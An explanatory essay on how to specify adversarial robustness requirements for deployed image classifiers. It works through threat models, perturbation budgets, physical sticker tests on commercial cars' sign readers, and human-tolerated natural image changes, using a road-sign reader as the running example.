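# How much adversarial robustness to require of a deployed model

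## What a robustness requirement states

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to mislead it. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which sort pictures by what they show. An image classifier can score very well on ordinary test pictures and still fail on altered copies that a person can't tell from the originals. Whoever deploys a model has to decide which alterations it must withstand, how large they may be, and how often it may still fail. A robustness requirement records these decisions so that someone else can check whether the model meets them.

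In a widely reproduced case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the object in a picture, now labeled it a gibbon (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

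For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then changed it in that direction by a step of size ε. The change to the whole picture is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J measures the error of a network with parameters θ on a picture x whose correct label is y, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which J rises.

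Changes this small do damage because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If n values each move by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by εmn. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 0.01, with weights of average size 0.1, shifts the total by about 3. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

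Ordinary testing can easily miss this kind of weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't sample at random and could still find one.

### The terms, applied to a road-sign reader

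Suppose a car maker wants a model that reads road signs. Software cuts a small colour picture of each sign out of the camera image, and the model assigns it to one of 43 classes, the number in the German Traffic Signs data set that researchers use for experiments. Somebody might tamper with a sign or its picture to make the car misread a speed limit. It is unclear how likely this is. Carlini and colleagues give misread road signs as an example of a security threat, but concede in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

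A *perturbation* is a change to an input, and a *distance function* is the rule that measures its size. Take three pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker raises the first by 0.03, lowers the second by 0.04 and leaves the third alone, so the perturbation is the vector (0.03, −0.04, 0). The three usual distance functions give it three different sizes:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value: 0.04.
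- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all changes, ignoring their signs: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

The *budget*, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the attacker is assumed to make, and it has meaning only for a stated norm. A budget of 0.05 would allow this perturbation under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms but forbid it under the ℓ1 norm. The norms differ much more when the whole picture changes. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.031, the ℓ2 norm is 1.74 and the ℓ1 norm is about 96.

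The distance function and the budget are part of the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a robustness claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, can always replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of something else.

Suppose the car maker tests the reader on 1,000 pictures. It reads 960 of them correctly when they are unperturbed, so its *clean accuracy* is 96%. For 240 of those 960, at least one perturbation within the budget causes a wrong reading. The reader gets the other 720 right under every permitted perturbation, so its *robust accuracy* is 72%. Its *robust error* is 28%, which includes the 40 pictures it misread without any perturbation.

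### The parts of a complete requirement

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew on 74 earlier studies to work out what a robustness audit needs. According to them, a robustness claim must identify the system or component being assessed, its expected behaviour, the criterion for accepting a result, and the test conditions. If the test involves an attacker, the claim must also specify the threat model.

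A robustness requirement has to state which changes an attacker may make to an input, which distance function measures them, and how large they may be. Sometimes no distance function is suitable. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone disguising malware cares only that the program still does its work and gets past the detector. In that case, the attacker is limited to changes that keep the program working, and the size of those changes hardly matters.

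A robustness requirement also states what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four cases. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. A second kind has only the training data and practises on a substitute model. A third can query the model and see the probabilities it assigns, and a fourth sees only the class it chooses. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume the attacker knows the defence fully, following the old cryptographic principle that a method can't be counted on to stay secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

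The requirement must also specify which inputs it covers. The car maker learns little about night driving from tests on daylight pictures. Even a mathematical proof of robustness usually applies only to the particular pictures checked.

A robustness requirement also states the tolerated failure rate and defines failure, since misreading a stop sign may matter more than confusing two parking signs. A rate of zero is seldom realistic. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public ranking of robust image classifiers, described in *RobustBench* (2020). The leading model they show for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dates from March 2021 and had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

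The last item, the evidence that the buyer will accept, is easy to forget. It matters because nobody can, in general, compute robust accuracy exactly for neural networks of useful size. Testers run attacks, but an attack can miss a perturbation that works, so the result is an upper bound on the true figure. Certification methods, which prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, give a lower bound, which Croce and colleagues note is often far below the true figure. Suppose the requirement is 70%, the model classifies 74% of the pictures correctly under attack, and the proofs cover 60%. Whether the model passes then depends on which evidence the requirement accepts.

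A complete requirement for the road-sign reader might run as follows, with invented accuracy figures:

> The reader names the correct class for at least 95% of unaltered daylight pictures of German road signs. For at least 70% of these pictures, it also names the correct class under every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 4/255 (ℓ∞ norm). The attacker has complete knowledge of the model. The supplier demonstrates both figures on 2,000 pictures kept out of training, using AutoAttack and a second attack that an outside tester designs for this model.

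AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that run one after another. The requirement "The reader shall be robust to adversarial attacks up to ε = 8/255" is incomplete, although its larger number makes it look stricter than the complete version. It does not specify a norm, an attacker, a set of pictures, a failure rate or a test. A supplier could claim to meet it with a model that one weak attack had failed to break on a handful of pictures.

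Published defences have been nearly as vague. Dong and colleagues list the intended threat model of each model in their benchmark. Of the 14 defended models, six are listed with both a norm and a budget, two with only a norm, and six as "General".

### Where the customary budgets come from

The complete example also has a weakness, because its budget of 4/255 was not based on anything about cars or attackers. The number comes from a research model for German traffic signs, one of those that *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) evaluates.

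Risse and colleagues found that researchers usually picked a budget without giving concrete reasons for it. A few values had become standard under the ℓ∞ norm: 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five reported a handful, and only five examined the range at any length. Three of those last five studied randomized smoothing, which yields a guaranteed radius for each input anyway.

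Some researchers have given reasons for their budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST budget of 0.25 in a footnote. They argued that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with values that vary within a range of width 0.5, as human readers do. They also suggested that a classifier should ignore any change finer than the precision of the sensor. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from the literature and explain that these are meant to be small enough for the correct label to stay the same.

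That last reason is sound, but it sets only an upper limit. It rules out a budget large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, but doesn't help to choose among smaller ones. The budgets in common use are also inconsistent. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas three of the ImageNet defences in Dong and colleagues' list were designed for 16/255. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench sets budgets of 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, although a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

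Recent papers still set perturbation budgets arbitrarily or by convention, despite the criticism. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) again describes perturbation sizes as arbitrary choices for each data set, and proposes to pick the size at which attacks reach a chosen success rate. This suits an experiment on training but would be perverse as a product requirement, since a weaker model would be held to a smaller budget. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) runs every attack that takes a budget at 8/255, a software library's default, and lists the lack of any other value as a limitation. *SORA* (2026), on faster adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs), adopts 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", but lowers it to 3/255 for one set of grey-scale medical images so as not to change what they show. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in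 *Adversarial Frontiers* that benchmarks still rely on a single arbitrary budget. When they varied the budget under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

A conventional value is defensible for a benchmark. Two research groups comparing training methods need to run the same test, so sharing a number matters more than where it came from. The car maker needs a budget based on what an attacker can do to a sign, and agreement among researchers doesn't establish that. If the budget is too small, the sign reader passes its test but fails on the road. If it is much too large, the car maker may pay for protection nobody needs, and the sign reader may misread more signs on ordinary days.

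Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained more broadly that most papers on defences studied abstract games with no tie to a specific security concern. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but defend them as an exercise, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is a good argument for testing against some ℓp budget, but it gives no basis for choosing a particular one.

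Owotogbe and colleagues ask for both standardised measures and thresholds tailored to the risks of the domain. These demands are compatible, since two firms can both report robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm and still need different perturbation budgets. When the researchers put 43 such recommendations to 128 practitioners, at least 60% agreed with each one, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them work better.

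*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on models that read marked ballots, examines a perturbation budget for that particular use. Perturbations of up to 8/255 were imperceptible on the ballot images, and they became noticeable from 16/255. This gives a reason for using the customary budget of 8/255 here, but visibility limits the attacker only if somebody looks at the ballots.

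Risse and colleagues promised "concrete recommendations for researchers and practitioners" to help with this choice. Most of their recommendations are about comparing classifiers, which they want researchers to do using robust error across all budgets. For choosing a budget, they offer a table and some advice. The table lists the smallest and largest distances between differently labelled examples in six data sets, including German Traffic Signs, so that a reader can judge whether a perturbation is small or large for that data. The advice is to motivate any threat model carefully, taking into account all available context. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had already told researchers to justify any ℓp bound, so the table is the main advance. But Risse and colleagues give no procedure for turning its distances into a budget, which a car maker using the traffic sign row would still need.

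## From operating conditions to a threat model

The car maker can't set a budget for its sign reader until it knows who might tamper with a sign and how they would go about it. Gilmer and colleagues worked out what a realistic set of rules has to settle: what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and who moves first. Arranged for practical use, their points become six questions:

1. Who gains if the model makes a mistake, and from which mistake?
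2. Where can that person touch the input?
3. What do they know about the model?
4. How many tries do they get?
5. What limits the changes they can make?
6. Is there a cheaper way to the same goal?

Papers on defences usually answer only the question about limits, and they answer it with a number.

### How the answers change the requirement

Some mistakes are more useful to an attacker than others. Researchers call an attack targeted if the attacker needs one specific error and untargeted if any error will do. A banned visitor who wants to get past a face recognition camera needs only an untargeted attack, while someone who has to pass for an authorised visitor needs a targeted one. An attacker who wants cars to speed past a school needs the sign reader to take a 30 for an 80, and gains nothing if it confuses two parking signs. The car maker can therefore set a strict limit on the rate of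 dangerous confusions and a looser one for the rest. It also has to say which kind of attack its figure refers to. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but not the other way round, so the same model looks better when testers count only targeted attacks.

Where the attacker can alter the input determines which distance function makes sense, if any does. Someone who uploads a file controls every pixel exactly and can spread a tiny change over the whole picture. An attacker who must go through a camera has to alter the object itself, with paint or stickers. Those changes have to survive distance, viewing angle and daylight, but they can be as bold as the attacker likes. The ℓ∞ clause in the example requirement therefore describes an attacker who hardly exists for the sign reader. Nobody outside the car can shift pixel values by 4/255 after the camera has taken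 the picture without breaking into the car's computer, and anyone who had done that could change the reading directly.

Researchers disagree more about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, think that assuming full knowledge, as Carlini and colleagues advise, is too pessimistic for most companies, because an attacker who has the model, the training data and the defence probably has easier ways to do harm. They cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full knowledge. But they make two exceptions. One is a product that the attacker can buy and take apart. Researchers did this with the antivirus program Cylance. They worked out which strings of text it treated as a sign of harmless software, and got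 malicious files past it by adding those strings. The other is a leak, as when a facial recognition company left its code and training data on a badly configured web server. The sign reader falls under the first exception, since every car sold contains a copy of it.

Limits on the number of tries help only if they are very tight. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defended handwritten-digit model of the time by drawing a line at a random angle across each picture, using no knowledge of the model. The median number of tries before it made a mistake was six. A social media site that bans people after their first forbidden upload might hold off an attacker like that, but people sending mail through a filter can try variations all day, and nobody can stop a car's owner from driving past the same sign a hundred times.

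The order of moves matters too. If attackers have to commit first, the defender can collect their inputs and train a new model on them, but a model left in place for years has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining because an attack takes time to build and may stop working when the model changes. A requirement for a frequently updated model can therefore include a deadline for responding to new attacks and rely less on a large budget set in advance.

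Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of limits on what an attacker may change. The last column of the table adds what a requirement would have to specify for each level.

| Limit on the attacker | Example | What the requirement has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable: nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No compelling case found | A small distance from the original |
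| Content-preserving: any change, as long as the content survives | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to escape a copyright filter | When the content is still the same |
| Non-suspicious: any input that looks genuine to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards | What would make an observer suspicious |
| Content-constrained: any input that carries the payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run | What the payload must still do |
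| Unconstrained: any input at all | An object held up to the camera of a stolen phone to unlock it | Only access and number of tries |

A small ℓp budget fits only the top row, and they could find no real product under threat in that row. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but they can give up some of it when they need to. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture or a strange border.

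A defence against one level may be useless against another. The defended digit model withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, which is large for that data, but it misclassified every image when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels and left the digit legible.

Attackers may also have an easier method than fooling the model. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Drivers who want to avoid a speeding ticket can buy a clear spray meant to make their number plate unreadable in photographs. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a criminal could subtly alter a scan so that a model reports cancer, but changing the patient's record would be much less work. In such cases, a more robust model leads attackers to use the easier method instead. The money is better spent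 defending against that method, and the car maker has to spend some of it on handling missing stop signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

However, an easier route, such as knocking over a sign, makes an attack on the model unnecessary only if it gives the attacker the same result. People notice a toppled sign and put it back up, but a sticker that only machines misread could stay in place for months and affect every car of one make.

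### What is known of real attackers

Phishing offers some of the best recent evidence, because the attackers have to put their work online. Many detectors recognise a fake login page by its resemblance to a well-known brand's site. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven such detectors on up to 451,000 phishing pages that criminals had put up between 2021 and 2023, and examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some pages exploited a weak point in the detector's procedure, for example by leaving out the login form. Others imitated harmless logos. Others used simple tricks, such as changing the logo's colour, writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals, or removing the logo so that detectors that rely on comparing logos had nothing to compare.

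An ℓp budget would have excluded most of these tricks as far too large, but small perturbations can also do harm. Ji and colleagues computed perturbations of the logos themselves that defeated logo-based detectors, and perturbations made for one detector often worked on others.

A phishing page has to deceive its human victim as well as the detector, which limits how the criminal can change it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that had slipped past a detector. Most participants fell for some of the pages but easily recognised others. A team deploying a phishing detector can therefore find out by experiment how much an attacker can change a page before it stops deceiving people.

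Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state the general point in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their paper, written by researchers and practitioners, draws on three case studies with large companies and reports that practitioners remain sceptical of research on adversarial attacks. Newer work makes the same claim about other fields. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers models that detect network intruders, there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it, and simple changes made blindly are more practical. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concluded from evaluations of deployed systems that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

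Testers should still use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best, and repeats this. A gradient attack follows much the same strategy and differs mainly in using gradients to choose the changes. With gradients, a tester can find in hours what a patient criminal might find in weeks. Real attackers' behaviour should determine only which changes the tester allows.

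The shortage of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with nobody working on robustness is unlikely to notice an attack that succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only six of 28 companies, across 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to making models robust. The survey asked about defence and did not directly measure how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues also reviewed published cases of supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. They kept eight, and several of those were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company. In one, a printed patch on a hat stopped a system from recognising the wearer's face, though a guard would have noticed the hat at once.

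### Tests on commercial sign readers

Direct evidence on road signs comes from tests on cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using printed signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work in general. They drove four recent car models from leading brands in the United States past stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers meant to hide the signs from the car. They made the stickers with three published methods, designing them on publicly available models because they had no access to the cars' software.

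The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, three times each. In 28 of them, the car read the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the inventors of the three methods had reported against research models. But the two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, and both targeted the stop sign function of the same car, so an average would not have been useful to that car's maker.

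Wang and colleagues suggest one reason for the many failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past it. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independently. The chance that it works throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives it about an 88% chance of success overall. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in this way, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% as reported to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

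However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every sticker, and the car that failed had it. The tests were also gentle in some respects, since Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and didn't adapt the stickers to the cars. An attacker who owned the car and kept adjusting the design might do better, so the low success rate is good evidence about stickers made for another model but much weaker evidence about this kind of attacker.

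With these findings the car maker can answer the six questions. Its threat model might read as follows, with an invented figure for the area:

> The attacker wants cars to miss a stop sign or to read a speed limit as higher than it is. They can put stickers on a real sign, covering up to a fifth of its face, as long as passing drivers still read it correctly. They own a car of this model and can use it to test stickers on signs as often as they like, but they have no access to the car's computer. An attack succeeds if the car shows the driver the wrong sign, or no sign, when the driver needs it.

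The threat model now limits the area an attacker can alter, instead of limiting the change to 4/255. Success depends on the whole car, including its memory, whereas the earlier requirement counted single pictures. A photo-sharing site would have a quite different threat model, because its users, unlike the car's attacker, control every pixel.

The car maker may still want an ℓ∞ figure as a general check on the model's quality, for the reason Carlini and colleagues give, but it can't derive the size of that figure from the threat model.

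### When no adversarial requirement is needed

Sometimes the answer to the six questions is that nobody is likely to attack. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how a safety team can record this conclusion, using the example of a driverless regional train. The train's track detector marks every pixel in a camera picture that belongs to the track. Under the heading "lack of robustness", they separate deliberate attacks from natural variation in the pictures, and then set attacks aside.

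There are two stated reasons for not requiring the train's detector to be robust to adversarial examples. The system's risk analysis judged the likelihood that someone would craft them to hijack the train's behaviour "negligibly small", and even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening a model against them. A separate requirement still applies: somebody must write down why the detector doesn't need this robustness, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways must approve the argument.

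This is a good procedure because it turns an unstated omission into a decision that an auditor can question. However, the two reasons aren't equally good. If hardening a model works poorly, the team should look for another form of protection, but that doesn't make an attack less likely. The justification therefore depends entirely on the risk analysis, and Schnitzer and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at "negligibly small". They could have supported that estimate by asking whether an attacker has an easier route, since someone who wants to stop a regional train can block the line.

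Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, defends the same conclusion on philosophical grounds, by asking when a model's users can be said to know that its answers are correct. People can be fooled too, for example by a mule painted to look like a zebra. Yet visitors to an ordinary zoo know they are looking at zebras, because painted mules are not a realistic possibility there. On this view, a model's vulnerability to tricks matters only if the model is used where such tricks are likely, and a company can make them less likely by controlling who has access. Raff and colleagues suggest practical ways to do this, such as asking for a credit card before anyone may use the model.

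The obvious objection is that attackers adapt once a system matters to them. Spammers began to misspell the words that filters checked for, and phishers have good reason to tamper with logos when detectors rely on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use statistical malware detectors where attackers have little incentive to evade them, for instance against older malware that unsophisticated criminals still use. That protection disappears if the detector becomes successful enough to be worth evading. Vandenburgh concedes in a footnote that robustness in the strong sense may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are sophisticated, such as in face recognition and bot detection on social media.

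The objection is right about the danger but doesn't help a team choose a budget. Spammers and phishers adapted by the easiest methods that worked, and hardening a model against changes of 8/255 would not have stopped them from leaving out a logo. A team that can update its model quickly does better to watch for attacks and respond. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which also gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that attackers could have altered. The car maker has to anticipate more because its cars stay on the road for many years.

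An argument that no adversarial requirement is needed should list the facts it depends on: who has access, how many copies are in use, and how much someone could gain from an error. When one of these changes, the experts have to reassess the argument.

### Natural changes and the human-tolerated range

Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attackers but still require the railway track detector to cope with sensor noise, bad light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions. They want experts to set a minimum performance for each condition according to how likely and how serious the condition is. They offer no method for deciding how much dirt or fog the detector should be expected to handle.

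In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human eyesight as the standard for robustness. If a change to a picture doesn't affect people's ability to recognise what it shows, it shouldn't affect the model's either. To apply this rule, they measured the change, found the point at which people start to fail, and tested models up to that point.

They couldn't use the settings of the image software as a measure, because the same setting has different effects on different pictures. Brightening a dark photograph makes it easier to read, whereas brightening a pale one makes it harder. They used two existing measures of image quality. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite if a person can't see the change at all. VIF (visual information fidelity) is 1 if the altered picture is as good as the original, falls towards 0 as it gets worse, and rises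 above 1 if the change improves it. The visual change Δᵥ is then

- 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is greater than 1;
- 1 − VIF, in all other cases.

A frosted picture with a VIF of 0.16 therefore has a visual change of 0.84.

Hu and colleagues next chose the kinds of change, starting with 50 from two software collections. They compared these with a checklist of hazards in computer vision and kept the 45 that could plausibly cause an accident. Of those, 31 could vary continuously in strength. From the 31 they chose eight that correspond to different hazards: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

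About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon's crowdwork platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants had to say whether it showed a car. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a machine fair. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of pictures, one original and one altered, and five people judged every picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The ImageNet photographs alone produced 80,000 answers.

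To find the limits, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. A statistical test then identified the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this twice. One limit concerns accuracy, meaning how often people gave the correct answer. The other concerns consistency, meaning how often people gave the same answer for the altered picture as for the original, whether or not it was correct. A model's owner can check consistency without labelled pictures, which is useful once the model is in operation. Hu and colleagues found these limits for ImageNet photographs:

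| Change | Accuracy holds up to Δᵥ = | Answers stay the same up to Δᵥ = |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

So people tolerate a great deal of frost. The order of the two frost limits seems odd, because answers that stay the same can't become less accurate. But different people judged the two versions of a picture, and they occasionally disagreed even when the versions were nearly identical, so the baseline for consistency is below 100%. The two limits also come from separate tests, so it would be unwise to rely on the gap between 0.84 and 0.91.

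The resulting requirement for frost has two parts. For visual changes of up to 0.84, the model must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals. For changes of up to 0.91, it must keep its answer as often as it does on pictures with hardly any frost. Hu and colleagues checked 13 well-known models against such requirements, using random pictures and settings within the permitted range, and none passed with 95% confidence.

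That sounds worse than it is. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, spotted cars with 99.53% accuracy on the original pictures and 99.08% under Gaussian noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The test adds 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference, which was 0.61 points, to the drop, and the total must be zero or less. Here it was about 1.5 points. To pass with that spread, ResNet50 would have had to score a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which means more than 100%. The rule fails a model when the evidence is uncertain, as a safety rule perhaps should, but with batches of only 50 pictures, a model this accurate could not pass. Results on the small CIFAR-10 pictures are more worrying, with frost lowering accuracy by between 2 and 5 points and changes in contrast lowering it by up to 8.

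The car maker could copy the method but not the numbers. For CIFAR-10 both frost limits were 0.61, so the ranges depend on the kind of picture, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't carry over. Telling 43 signs apart is also harder than saying whether a picture contains a car. Drivers usually see a sign for much longer than 200 milliseconds, so they might well tolerate more in an experiment with realistic viewing times.

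### Why passing a frost test says little about attack

Hu and colleagues draw the settings at random, so their test measures a model's average accuracy over the possible frost patterns. Suppose that for every picture, 1% of those patterns make the model fail. The test will report an accuracy of about 99%, but someone who can choose the pattern will make the model fail on every picture, so its robust accuracy is zero.

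An attacker isn't limited to frost either, because someone who alters a file can adjust thousands of pixel values separately, while frost and blur have only a handful of settings. The perturbation that made a model classify the panda as a gibbon was invisible, so its visual change would be zero or close to it, well inside every range in the table. But of the eight kinds of change, only Gaussian noise could produce that perturbation, and only by an extremely unlikely coincidence.

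Robustness to attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to weather. Frost changes many pixels by far more than 4/255, so a model can withstand every perturbation within that budget and still fail in frosty conditions. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a large change under any ℓp norm, although a person would barely notice it. They also observe that the best defences against ℓp perturbations had not generalised to other kinds of change. The car maker needs separate clauses for winter conditions and stickers, each with its own limit and test.

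## Finding the largest perturbation worth requiring

The car maker can use its own pictures to set an upper limit on the budget for an ℓ∞ clause, although it can't get the budget itself from its threat model. A perturbation large enough to turn one sign into another should change the sign reader's answer, so the clause shouldn't require robustness to it.

In *Adversarial examples and where to find them*, the first version of their paper on comparing classifiers, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proposed finding this limit by measuring the distances between differently labelled examples. The idea is sound, but they set the limit twice as high as it should be, and the distances depend heavily on which examples are in the sample.

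### Measuring the scale of a data set

The measurement requires labelled examples and a distance function, but no model. It has four steps:

1. Rescale all values to the range from 0 to 1, so that a budget means the same thing for every data set.
2. Remove duplicates and corrupted examples.
3. For each example, compute the distance to every example with a different label and keep the smallest. This is the example's inter-class distance.
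4. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.

For 10,000 pictures, the third step compares at most 50 million pairs, which takes a computer little time. The search should be exact, because a fast approximate method can miss the nearest neighbour and make the classes look further apart than they are.

Risse and colleagues did this for five sets of pictures and one set of smartphone sensor readings, which record what a person is doing. Under the ℓ∞ norm they found these values, to which the last column adds half the smallest distance:

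| Data set | Examples | Smallest distance | Largest distance | Half the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.135 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 98,139 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.135 |
| Human activity recognition | 2,947 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
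| German Traffic Signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.035 |

Turning an MNIST digit into its nearest neighbour from another class almost always requires changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white, or the reverse. Two of the traffic sign pictures show different signs, yet no pixel value differs between them by more than 0.07, or about 18/255. The budget of 0.3 that researchers often use for MNIST is more than four times that distance.

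Risse and colleagues don't explain why the traffic-sign pictures are so close together, but darkness is a plausible reason. If every value in two night-time pictures lies between 0 and 0.07, the pictures can't be more than 0.07 apart, whatever signs they show. The car maker should look at its closest pairs. If nobody can read the signs in them, a requirement for daylight pictures should exclude them, and the smallest distance between the remaining pictures may be considerably larger.

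The scale has to be measured separately for each norm. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet have the same smallest distance under the ℓ∞ norm, but their smallest distances are 3.61 and 5.24 under the ℓ2 norm, and about 131 and 369 under the ℓ1 norm. The number of values in each example largely determines the size of the ℓ1 distances.

Risse and colleagues also hint at a lower limit. They argue that a perturbation too small to reach even the nearest example with the same label probably shouldn't influence the answer. The same calculation would then give both ends of a range. This doesn't work on Tiny ImageNet, where the lower limit would be above the upper one because the nearest picture with a different label is closer than the nearest one with the same label.

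### Why the limit is half the distance

The two closest MNIST digits with different labels are 3.03 apart under the ℓ2 norm. An attacker who can change either digit by half that distance, about 1.5, can turn both into the same image, so any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from that budget. Risse and colleagues put the threshold at about 3, because an attacker can then turn one digit into the other.

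If two pictures with different labels are a distance D apart, averaging their pixel values gives a picture that is D/2 from each. A model's answer for this average can match at most one of the two labels, so with a perturbation budget of D/2, every model fails on at least one of the originals.

For the two closest traffic signs, D/2 is 0.035, or about 9/255. If a value is 100 in one picture and 118 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can reach 109 from either picture by changing the value by 9. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is just below D/2. It would seem to be well within the limit on the reading by Risse and colleagues, since the full distance is about 18/255.

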